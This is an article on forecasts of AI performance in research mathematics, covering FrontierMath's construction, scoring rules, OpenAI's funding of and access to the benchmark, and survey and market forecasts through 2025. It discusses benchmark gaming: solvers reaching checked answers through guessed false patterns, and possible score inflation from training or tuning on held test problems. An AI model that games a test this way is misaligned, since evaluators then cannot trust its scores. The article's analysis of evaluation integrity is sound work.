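# Forecasts of AI performance in research mathematics, and how they fared

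## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasts of AI performance in research mathematics predict how well AI systems will handle the kind of problem that professional mathematicians work on, rather than school exercises or contest puzzles. Since 2023, they have come from surveys, prediction markets, mathematicians and the heads of AI companies. Some predict a test score. Others give a date for an event, such as the solution of a famous problem, or the probability that it will happen by the end of the year.

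Around 2023, few people used AI in mathematics. Those who did had begun with problems whose solutions they already knew, to see whether the methods worked, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Few people had expected it so soon, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

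### Scores, formal proofs and open problems

A score on final-answer problems is the easiest thing to forecast, because it is the easiest to measure. A computer compares the model's answer, usually a number, with the right one. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard and mostly unpublished problems from the research institute Epoch AI, works this way. Nobody grades the reasoning, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that a model can get full credit without giving a logically correct argument.

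Suppose a problem asks for the largest number of regions into which a disc can be cut by joining every pair of five points on its edge with straight lines. One point gives 1 region, two give 2, three give 4 and four give 8. Someone who guesses that the number doubles each time will answer 16, which is correct, but the doubling rule is false because six points give at most 31 regions. A grader who sees only the "16" can't tell the guesser from someone who worked out the count properly. Asking for a proof of the rule would expose the guess, since a false rule can't be proved.

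*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that someone, usually with a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. Forecasts of this type ask when AI will produce a formal proof of a given statement, which may be a theorem that people proved long ago. One example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved it in the 1990s. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an AI had written a formal proof, which according to Hales took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on a formal proof by a more modern route, explained in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the AI's version followed a 1995 exposition of the original argument.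 The AI had a huge amount to translate and fill in, but it solved no open problem, because the main line of the argument was already on paper.

An open problem is a precisely stated question for which nobody has a proof or a disproof, so there is no such exposition to follow. Quanta Magazine mentions the question of whether sums like π + e can be written as fractions, which a teenager can understand but no mathematician could answer when the article appeared in April 2026. Someone working on a problem like this may not know whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and skill at writing out known arguments doesn't help until an argument has been found. People have also already tried and failed to solve the problems on such lists. For example, Epoch AI's January 2026 *FrontierMath* announcement of a benchmark of open problems says that professional mathematicians had attempted each one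 without success.

Conversely, AI can solve an open problem and produce only an ordinary paper, with no formal proof. A forecast about open problems can therefore come true even if a forecast about formal proofs of the same results does not.

All of these forecasts start from a question that somebody has already posed, but posing good questions is a large part of research. *First Proof* (2026), a test of AI on ten research questions, describes its subject as the final and best-specified stage of research, when mathematicians already understand the question and the framework around it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) discusses a more ambitious goal, a system that makes discoveries that are interesting by its own criteria, though people may already know them or not care about them. A prediction that AI will "do research mathematics" could mean any of these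 things, so it is hard to score unless the forecaster specifies which.

### What a Lean check guarantees

Most of the formal proofs in question are in Lean, a programming language and the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians (Taylor 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). A proof in Lean can cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library that holds nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks every step of a proof, regardless of where the proof came from. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that users also run other, independently written checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the rest. This precaution became more important in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding such bugs. If all the checkers accept a proof, the statement follows from Lean's definitions and axioms, unless Lean's logic is flawed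 or all the checkers share a bug. A user can also have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on, which reveals any step the author left blank.

The check does not establish that the formal statement means what its author intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states explicitly. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). If Fermat's Last Theorem is written in Lean in the obvious way, for all natural numbers a, b and c, the resulting statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

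That slip is harmless, because Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that makes a statement easier than intended is more worrying, because Lean can then accept a proof that is mistaken for a major success. The code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had published with Lean code in October 2026, and found that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a forecaster waiting for a "Lean-verified" result could easily have counted all 290.

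The check also doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof as correct, but leaves the proof's new ideas to be explained later. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, which passed 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So a forecast that AI would help to prove the hypothesis has come true, but a forecast that AI would give mathematicians a proof they could read has so far not.

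### Scoring numbers, ranges and probabilities

Suppose five people forecast the best AI score on a benchmark at the end of the year, and they answer 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%. The median forecast is the middle one, 50%. The average is 54% because the highest answer raises it, but the median would stay at 50% even if that answer were 100%. If the actual score is 70%, the median forecast was 20 points too low. The result came early in the sense that AI reached 50% sooner than the middle forecaster expected.

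A single number doesn't show how sure the forecaster was, so many surveys also ask for a range. An 80% credible interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Someone who gave 35% to 65% in the example missed. One miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since well-judged 80% intervals should still miss one time in five. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the outcome, is more informative over many questions. If only five out of ten intervals contain it, the ranges were probably too narrow, because true 80% intervals would do that badly or worse only about 3% of the time. That figure assumes that misses are independent, but in AI they often aren't. One unexpectedly strong model can push a dozen scores out of their ranges in the same month. Forecasters can also inflate their coverage by giving very wide ranges, since 0% to 100% always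 contains the outcome.

For yes-or-no questions, such as "Will AI prove conjecture X by the end of the year?", the usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average over all the questions ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier Scores*).

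| Probability given | Score if AI proves it | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The Brier rule squares the difference so that forecasters can expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 70% and reports q. Their expected penalty under the Brier rule is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest at exactly q = 0.7. A simpler rule would award each forecaster the probability they gave to whatever happened. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, rejects this rule. Under it, the same forecaster's expected score would be 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is 0.3 + 0.4q. This grows with q, so their best move would be to report 100% even though they believe 70%.

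The Brier score penalizes forecasters fairly lightly for being certain and wrong, since it never exceeds 1. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, has no upper limit on the penalty. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares a forecaster who is certain and wrong under this rule to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and goes bankrupt. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal for anyone who gave a famous problem a 0% chance of being solved.

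A Brier score on one question is very weak evidence of skill. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. On any single question, though, the better forecaster scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. That variation is so much larger than the 0.01 gap that it takes a great many questions to tell the two forecasters apart. For the same reason, a person who gave a 10% chance to something that then happened may have made a sensible forecast.

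### Early, late and not yet due

A forecast can also include a date. If a forecaster's median date for an AI proof of conjecture X is the end of 2030, they think the proof is as likely to come before then as after. If AI proves X in 2026, the event is early and the forecaster expected too little of AI. If 2031 begins without a proof, the event is late and they expected too much. A proof in the autumn of 2030 would be on time. "On time" has no sharp boundary, and a miss of six months is a lot for a forecast made one year ahead but very little for one made ten years ahead.

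If the proof exists in December 2026, that forecast was too slow. If it doesn't, four years remain, and nobody can say yet that the forecast was too fast. Similarly, a sceptic's claim that AI won't prove X before 2031 can be refuted any day but can't be confirmed until 2031.

This skews any scorecard compiled before the due dates. Suppose ten conjectures have median dates between 2030 and 2040, and AI has proved three of them by December 2026. All three forecasts that can be scored so far were too slow, and that would be true even if the other seven conjectures stayed unproved for a century. A fairer test compares the number of proofs so far with the number the forecasters expected across all ten. If they gave each conjecture a 10% chance of being proved by the end of 2026, they expected one proof and got three. If those chances were right, three or more proofs would still occur about 7%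 of the time, again treating the ten as independent. The result is some evidence that the forecasters were too slow, but much weaker evidence than "three out of three" suggests.

### What resolution criteria have to settle

A forecast can't be scored until someone can say whether the outcome o is 0 or 1. Resolution criteria are the written rules for what makes a forecast true or false. Metaculus tries to write its questions so that everyone understands beforehand which outcomes count. In mathematics, the rules have to cover how hard the problem must be, how autonomous the AI was, whether the result is new, and who judges.

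Difficulty matters because "open problem" can mean anything from a loose end in last year's paper to the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts the institute's open problems into four tiers of significance. Even a "moderately interesting" problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A "solid result" is one that a strong researcher in the area would be pleased to have as typical of their work. These are judgments, and Thomas Bloom, one of the three mathematicians on the project's editorial board, remarks there that tastes differ widely, even within the board. A forecast that names a specific problem avoids this disagreement but is narrower.

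The same result can count as a success or a failure for AI, depending on how much human help the scoring rule allows. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a question about an optimisation method from 1983. Ryu told Quanta Magazine that the model kept producing wrong proofs, so Ryu picked out the correct pieces and fed them back in. Proving a simplified version this way took about 12 hours over three days, and the full result took a few more days. Until September 2026, Epoch AI's *Open Problems* would have credited this result to humans, because it credited AI only for completely autonomous work. Epoch AI then changed its policy on collaborations, after several cases in which people had more actively directed the AI.

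It can be hard to find out whether a result is new. A problem may stay on a list of open problems for years after somebody has solved it in an obscure paper, and Quanta Magazine reports that AI's apparent power in earlier years often came from finding such forgotten proofs. A rediscovery is useful to mathematicians, and it would count as a discovery under criteria that require only "a solution to a problem on the list", but it might not if the proof has to be new.

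Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* bar a question's author from having the authority to resolve it. Lean can do much of the judging if people agree on the formal statement in advance, and Epoch AI limits its open problems to those whose solutions a program can verify. Otherwise experts have to read the papers, which is slow, and the first answer may not stand. Three of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, none of which had come with Lean code, were retracted within about a month because of a sign error. They would have counted as proofs in a question resolved on the day of the announcement.

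## How FrontierMath was built and what was expected of it at launch

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath on 8 November 2024, alongside a paper by the mathematician Elliot Glazer and colleagues, as a set of hundreds of original problems that would each take a specialist hours or days to solve. It designed the benchmark so that nobody would have to read a proof to mark an answer. The best models were by then scoring over 90% on older mathematics tests such as GSM-8K and MATH, so those tests could measure little further progress.

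### How a problem was made

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, including professors, Fields medallists and question-setters for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known contest for school students. Epoch AI paid them up to $1,000 a problem and collected the problems over the messaging app Signal, according to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* The secrecy was meant to keep the problems out of training data, because a model that has seen a solution online can repeat it without being able to solve the problem itself.

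Every problem needed an answer that a program could check. Usually this was an exact whole number, but it could also be a matrix or a formula written in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It also had to be "guessproof", meaning that someone who hadn't done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing it. Other mathematicians then checked that the problem was correct and unambiguous, rated its difficulty and looked for shortcuts. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20, which Epoch AI thought comparable to other large benchmarks. The real rate was much higher. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

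In a blog post, *FrontierMath* (2024), Evan Chen, who has helped to mark the IMO, explained how writing problems for the benchmark differs from writing them for a contest. A good contest problem needs a new idea but shouldn't need long calculations or specialised knowledge, since the contestants have only pencil and paper. FrontierMath problems also need a new idea, but they call for long calculations and specialised knowledge too, because an AI can run code and has read a great deal of mathematics. Contest answers are often easy to guess and hard to prove, so markers have to read the argument. FrontierMath can do without proofs because, when the solver has a computer, the setter can ask for a number that is very hard to obtain without understanding the problem. Chen called this an imperfect replacement for a proof, but found the organisers "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems whose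 answer could be guessed by extending a pattern.

The format also affects which mathematics gets tested. Number theory and combinatorics, where answers are naturally numbers, made up about 34% of the subject labels on the problems. Heather Macbeth cited that figure from the launch paper on the Lean community's chat server, in *FrontierMath, a benchmark for evaluating advanced mathema...* (2024), and suggested that people who work on formal proof should collect hard problems of the opposite kind, for which "the proof is the point". A high FrontierMath score is therefore weaker evidence about fields such as analysis and geometry, where many results can't be reduced to a number.

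According to Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, Glazer rated each problem on three scales: how much background knowledge it needs, how many hours an expert would take to find the key ideas, and how many more to carry them out. Epoch AI roughly described about 25% of the problems as undergraduate or IMO level (Tier 1), 50% as graduate level (Tier 2) and 25% as research level (Tier 3). Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist who later wrote problems for the harder Tier 4, rates the first three tiers lower, at advanced undergraduate and beginning graduate level, in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The base set eventually held 300 problems, of which Epoch AI published ten (Our World in Data, *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models*, 2026), too few for outsiders to settle how hard the set was.

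### A sample problem

One of the problems published at launch is to count the points on the curve x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 over a field with 5¹⁸ elements. Kim Morrison translated it into Lean in a chat thread as an easy one to start with.

A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The smallest one needed here has five elements, 0 to 4, and its arithmetic works like a clock with five hours, so 3 + 4 = 2. There are larger fields with 25 elements, 125 and so on through the powers of 5. A point on the curve is a triple (x, y, z), not all zero, that satisfies the equation. Two triples count as the same point if one is a multiple of the other.

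Since 5¹⁸ is about 3.8 trillion, checking every triple is hopeless. For small fields, though, a program can simply count.

| Elements in the field | Elements plus one | Points on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 25 | 26 | 26 |
| 125 | 126 | 126 |
| 625 | 626 | 626 |
| 3,125 | 3,126 | 3,126 |
| 15,625 | 15,626 | 16,376 |

Someone who stopped after five rows would conclude that the number of points is always one more than the number of elements, and would submit 3,814,697,265,626. The correct answer is 3,814,708,984,376. The guess is off by only about 0.0003%, but it scores zero because the checker accepts only an exact match. A theorem of André Weil's guarantees that the answer lies within 11,718,750 of the guess, but that range still contains more than 23 million whole numbers, so requiring a large exact answer makes the problem hard to guess.

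The proper solution uses more of Weil's theorem. For a curve of this type, there are six complex numbers α₁, …, α₆ such that the number of points over the field with 5ᵏ elements is

5ᵏ + 1 − (α₁ᵏ + … + α₆ᵏ).

The six numbers are the same for every k, and the counts for k = 1, 2 and 3 are enough to determine them. Here those three counts are exactly 5ᵏ + 1, so the sum in brackets is zero each time. Together with a symmetry that the theorem also guarantees, this means the six numbers must be the solutions of α⁶ = −125. For k = 18, each term is (α⁶)³ = (−125)³ = −1,953,125. The six terms add up to −11,718,750, and subtracting that from 5¹⁸ + 1 gives the answer.

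A solver can get this far without proving anything, by remembering the theorem, assuming that it applies to this curve and having a computer count the points over three small fields. A solver could also reach the correct answer with less work, by guessing a false rule. In the last row of the table, the curve has 750 more points than the pattern predicts, and 750 is 6 × 5³. The solver might guess that the surplus is 6 × 5^(k/2) whenever k is a multiple of 6. For k = 18 this gives a surplus of 6 × 5⁹ = 11,718,750, which leads to the correct answer. The rule fails for k = 12, where the curve has 93,750 fewer points than 5¹² + 1, but FrontierMath would still give this solver full marks.

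The 1% limit is therefore a reviewer's judgment about how likely such shortcuts are, and nobody can measure that likelihood directly. It also depends on who is guessing. An expert who knew Weil's bound might correctly suspect that whoever wrote the problem had chosen a curve that reaches it.

### The launch scores

Of the six models Epoch AI tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 2% of the problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o solved about 1%, and Grok-2 Beta solved none, according to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*. Glazer and colleagues warned against reading much into the ranking, because with scores this low a single correct answer could change a model's position. They also reported that a model had solved one problem by running a few simple simulations and guessing, though the low scores showed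 that guessing failed on nearly all the others.

The models could write and run Python code. Epoch AI described their thinking time as ample, but Auguste Poiroux disagreed in the Lean chat thread. Each model had one attempt per problem and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Claude, Grok and GPT-4o reached that limit in more than 45% of their answers, and OpenAI advised reserving at least 25,000 tokens for the o1 models. Epoch AI allowed 1,000,000 tokens in its 2026 tests.

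The 2% score partly reflected a tight computing budget, so anyone who extrapolated from it started too low. When OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its new model o3 had scored about 25%, Poiroux objected that the two scores involved different levels of computing effort. The models had clearly improved, but it is hard to say how much of the jump was due to the model and how much to the budget.

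### What mathematicians expected

For the launch, Epoch AI interviewed Chen and three Fields medallists: Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds. Few of their remarks were predictions about FrontierMath.

Tao made the clearest such prediction. According to Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, he expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years". He thought that in the near term, the only way to solve them without a real expert in the area was to pair someone like a graduate student in a related field with a modern AI and algebra software. The problems resisted AIs for less than two years, since by the summer of 2026, Yang-Hui He reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 90% even on Tier 4.

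Tao was talking about the hardest problems, however, as Jason Rute pointed out in the Lean chat thread after the o3 announcement. Glazer had by then explained that the easiest quarter of the benchmark was at about IMO level. Anyone who read "several years" as a forecast for the overall score was applying it to many problems that Tao had not been describing. o3's 25% didn't refute his forecast, because a model could in principle score that much without solving a single Tier 3 problem, but the 2026 scores did refute it.

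Gowers said the problems "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve" and seemed to be at a different level from the IMO. He described their difficulty without predicting when AI would solve them, so later events don't make his statement wrong. But it was easy to read as a forecast, since most people assume that AI will take a long time to solve problems that a Fields medallist finds baffling.

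Yang-Hui He recalls that people at launch felt the benchmark would be "safe for years" and that machines would not get past 5%. His recollection is weaker evidence than a forecast written down at the time, because he joined the project only in 2025 and was writing in late 2026. Traders on the prediction market Manifold expected faster progress, and around the time of the launch they gave a 62% chance that an AI would score above 85% before 2028.

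The interviews had much more to say about research. Epoch AI asked when AI might automate most of it, finding and proving new theorems without human oversight. All four thought this possible in principle. Borcherds was the most willing to name a date:

> "So I'll go for about ten years or so."

That puts the rough median around 2034. Borcherds was certain only that it would not happen within a year, and almost certain that it would happen within a hundred years. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years, and expected a long period of collaboration between people and AI first. He added that full automation within a decade might be possible with something like a Manhattan Project behind it. Gowers expected AI to take the human "out of the loop" eventually but gave no date.

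Tao's three or four years end between late 2027 and late 2028, so his forecast could still come true. That has looked much less likely since November 2026, when AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Whether the forecast has already failed depends on how much human help "unassisted" allows. Borcherds's forecast isn't due for another eight years.

The interviewees were more optimistic about formal proof, and those predictions have fared better. Borcherds thought AI was "pretty close" to being able to formalise a great deal of human mathematics. Tao expected that within about five years a mathematician might explain a proof to an AI assistant that would help to formalise it. The AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came less than two years later. Chen instead predicted that AI would be very good at generating conjectures, would make it easier to enter a new field and would find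 mistakes "everywhere" in a random sample of papers. None of these three predictions had a date or a number, so they are hard to score.

Chen and Tao both explained their caution by stressing the lack of training material. In many research areas, Tao said, only about a dozen papers contain the relevant ideas. Mathematicians also publish their successes but not their failed attempts, so a model never sees how an expert responds when an approach fails. Tao thought the models of 2024 were very bad at responding to such failures. If AI is limited by data from human mathematicians, progress should be slow, because there isn't much more to collect.

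The interviewees suggested ways around the shortage, such as recording people as they work with AI, or using proof checkers to generate large amounts of artificial data. In its write-up, Epoch AI added reinforcement learning, which none of them had mentioned. This method trains a model by rewarding chains of reasoning that succeed, and OpenAI had already used it for o1. A model trained this way learns from its own failed attempts, so it needs far fewer human examples. Yang-Hui He lists reinforcement learning with checkable rewards among the changes between the chatbots of 2023 and the systems of 2026, along with longer thinking time and teams of AI agents that check each other's work. The mathematicians described the models fairly, but their dates were less accurate because a method for fixing the main weakness was already in use.

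### OpenAI's funding and access

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for it. The first public acknowledgement came on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3 and its score. A new version of the launch paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", which the four earlier versions had not done.

In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, brought the funding to wide attention. It argued that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Epoch AI had made them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss problems by email, and most people had assumed that Epoch AI would keep the questions and answers to itself. The post also relayed a second-hand report that OpenAI had access to both.

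Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the post, confirmed the access and apologised. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing its funder until around the o3 launch, and that "in hindsight we should have negotiated harder". Epoch AI had told only some contributors that an AI lab was involved, and it hadn't named the lab. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

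Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it couldn't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch AI also weakened the original excuse by conceding that, although it needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, the agreement had left it free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

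Epoch AI was preparing a hold-out set of 50 problems for independent testing, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Besiroglu's first reply had made it sound as if the set already existed, but commenters noticed that Glazer, writing on Reddit, described it as still under development. Glazer believed that o3's score was genuine but added that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

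Access to the problems could have raised OpenAI's scores in two ways. OpenAI could have trained on the solutions, though the verbal agreement prohibited this. One contributor doubted that a written promise would have been much better, since outsiders couldn't check it and companies sometimes train on test data without noticing. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could have tested many versions of a model on them and kept whichever methods raised the score. Over time the model would get better at FrontierMath in particular, and its score would overstate its ability on other problems of the same difficulty. OpenAI said it had not used the benchmark to guide the development of o1 or o3.

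In December 2024 the only evidence for o3's score came from the company that had built the model, funded the test and held the answers. This doesn't show that the score was inflated, but it means the score could settle only forecasts about "the best reported score", not forecasts about the best independently measured one. Anthropic and Google had no such access to the answers, so it can't explain their models' later high scores.

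Better evidence came in October 2025 from Tier 4, where OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, with solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once in two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. If access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, about three of the eight would be expected to come from the held-out group. Cheating or over-tuning would make that number lower, not higher. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a modest advantage, and the result doesn't show whether access helped o3, an earlier model whose score came from the older problem set. But it makes it unlikely that GPT-5 Pro owed its Tier 4 score mainly to OpenAI's access.

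## Forecasts of the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments to a general audience, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a survey asking people to predict the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. The survey had been open for three weeks when OpenAI announced o3's score on 20 December 2024. Earlier respondents knew of a best score of 2%, while later ones knew that OpenAI was claiming about 25%, so the survey recorded how much the announcement changed people's expectations.

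### The AI Digest survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded to the survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The organisers advertised it on Twitter, on their mailing list and among people they knew, and did not select respondents for their knowledge of mathematics. Some well-known AI researchers also shared their own forecasts, which may have brought in their followers. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes the respondents as fairly junior and expecting fast progress. About three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

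The question was "What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?" Manifold opened a market under the same title and copied the survey's rules. An AI system could use tools such as Python, but it couldn't have an unfair advantage over people. For example, it couldn't submit several answers and have only the best one counted. Its computing also couldn't cost more than the wages of a person who did equally well.

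The cost rule was hard to apply to o3 because OpenAI announced the model without saying how much it had spent. Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, explained on Manifold how they estimated a score that would count. OpenAI's chart showed a lower score of about 8% as well as the 25%. Lifland guessed that the lower score had cost $20 a problem and the higher one $10,000, and that hiring people to do as well would cost $200 and $1,000. By these guesses, the AI cost a tenth as much as people at 8% and ten times as much at 25%. If costs grow by a constant factor with each extra point, the AI and people cost the same halfway between the two scores, at about 16%. Lifland later cut the AI's estimated costs to $7 and $1,200, which moved the break-even point to 24%. Respondents after the o3 announcement saw 24% as the starting score, marked as unconfirmed.

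### Two opposite errors in one accurate median

The median of the 353 answers to the question was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. Epoch AI measured the outcome on 290 unpublished problems, so the median forecast was off by two problems. OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which it released in December 2025.

The forecasts made before and after o3 were much less accurate. Ho writes that the earlier median was "around 30% below" the outcome and the later one about 10% too high. These figures make sense only as percentage points, which puts the medians at roughly 11% before o3 and 51% after it. A relative difference of 30% would put the earlier median at about 28%, but according to Binksmith and colleagues, o3 had already exceeded that median with a score of 24% by the end of 2024.

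Suppose two people forecast 10% and 12% before the announcement, and three forecast 40%, 50% and 60% after it. The medians of the two groups are 11% and 50%, but the median of all five forecasts is 40%. If the outcome is 41%, the pooled median looks very accurate, even though the first group's median was 30 points too low and the second group's was 9 points too high.

The pooled median of 40% also depends heavily on the timing of OpenAI's o3 announcement, which determined how many people answered before and after it. Of the 413 forecasters on the survey's final leaderboard, 138 had answered before o3 and 275 after, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The median would have been about 30 points too low if the survey had closed on 19 December, and about 10 points too high if it had opened on 21 December.

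Respondents could also give an 80% credible interval, and 76.5% of the 132 valid intervals contained the outcome. That is close to the ideal 80%, but every interval was for the same score, so the 132 results are not independent. If the best score had been 60%, many of the intervals would have missed it. On another question in the survey, about AI companies' revenue, only 57.7% of the intervals contained the outcome. The FrontierMath figure is therefore weak evidence that these forecasters knew how uncertain they should be.

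### o3's score and the case for over-updating

Epoch AI never reproduced the 25% score that OpenAI claimed for o3. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. The highest score Epoch AI has recorded for o3 is about 18.7%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons why its results differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. It may have let the model use more computing. It may also have run o3 on an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used the later set of 290. The later set was probably harder, since about 25% of the early set was research-level, compared with 40% of the later one.

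The inflated starting score can explain part of the later forecasters' error. Their median forecast implied a rise of about 27 points, from 24% to 51%. By Epoch AI's figures, the score rose 22 points, from 18.7% to 40.7%. By this rough accounting, half of the 10-point error came from starting too high and half from expecting too much growth.

People may also have misjudged what a score of 25% meant. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025, a former IMO silver medallist recalls being frightened by the announcement and says it also shocked Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer, who expected o3 to "crush the IMO". OpenAI then released a smaller model, o3-mini, and reported that it scored 32% on FrontierMath with Python. The medallist tried o3-mini and, as far as the medallist knew, it couldn't solve any recent IMO problem. It also kept giving the wrong answer to a problem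 from a Hungarian school competition that five eighth- and ninth-graders had solved.

The essay's explanation is that problems with numerical answers often need less creativity than problems that ask for a proof, so some FrontierMath problems would be unexpectedly easy for an AI even when they involve advanced mathematics. OpenAI's results fit this explanation, because o3-mini solved 28% of the supposedly research-level problems, almost as high a share as in the whole set. If a later model scored 60%, the author couldn't have said whether it had become a better mathematician or had only solved the rest of the easy problems.

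One objection is that the author was using a weaker system than the one OpenAI had tested. Using its own scaffold, Epoch AI got only 11% from o3-mini. Glazer replied to the essay that OpenAI had let the model reason for much longer than ordinary users could, and that the model often used the time to find and correct its mistakes. Glazer had expected too much of o3, but not of AI as a whole, since other systems reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO in the summer of 2025.

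The forecasters who answered after o3 reacted too strongly to it, but the median forecast from before o3 missed by about three times as much as theirs. Most of the reaction was justified, even though OpenAI's figure was higher than any score Epoch AI could measure.

### How prediction markets moved

Manifold's first market had a top band of 30% to 100%. By January 2025 traders gave that band an 89% chance, so Manifold opened a new market with narrower bands. A small cash version of the new market closed on 12 February 2025 with the odds shown below. The October odds come from the play-money version, so the two columns don't come from exactly the same traders.

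| Best score at the end of 2025 | Odds in February 2025 | Odds in late October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | 6% | 57% |
| 35–40% | 9% | 16% |
| 40–45% (the outcome) | 12% | 9% |
| 45–50% | 15% | 8% |
| 50–65% | 21% | 5% |
| 65% or more | 38% | 5% |

Manifold's traders overestimated the score in February, when they gave a 59% chance to a score of at least 50%, and underestimated it by late October, when they gave a 57% chance to a score below 35%. They put no more than 12% on the correct band at either date. The survey's forecasts were first too low and then too high.

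The October odds made some sense at the time, because the best score Epoch AI had seen in a single run was 29% and only two months were left. In November, however, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%, and the year's best score reached 40.7% in December. On 13 November, Epoch AI also began letting models use ten times as many tokens on the test. In an earlier trial of that change, GPT-5's score had risen from 25% to 29%, though the difference could partly be chance. Some of the late rise may therefore have come from the higher token limit rather than from better models.

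Traders also disagreed about whose scores should count. One argued that companies had strong incentives to exaggerate, so their internal results were meaningless next to Epoch AI's. Another replied that a model with a good scaffold is a real AI system, and that its high score isn't fraudulent just because the bare model scores lower. Manifold had left the decision to AI Digest, which used Epoch AI's figures. The choice mattered less in December than it would have a year earlier, because OpenAI and Epoch AI by then reported nearly the same score.

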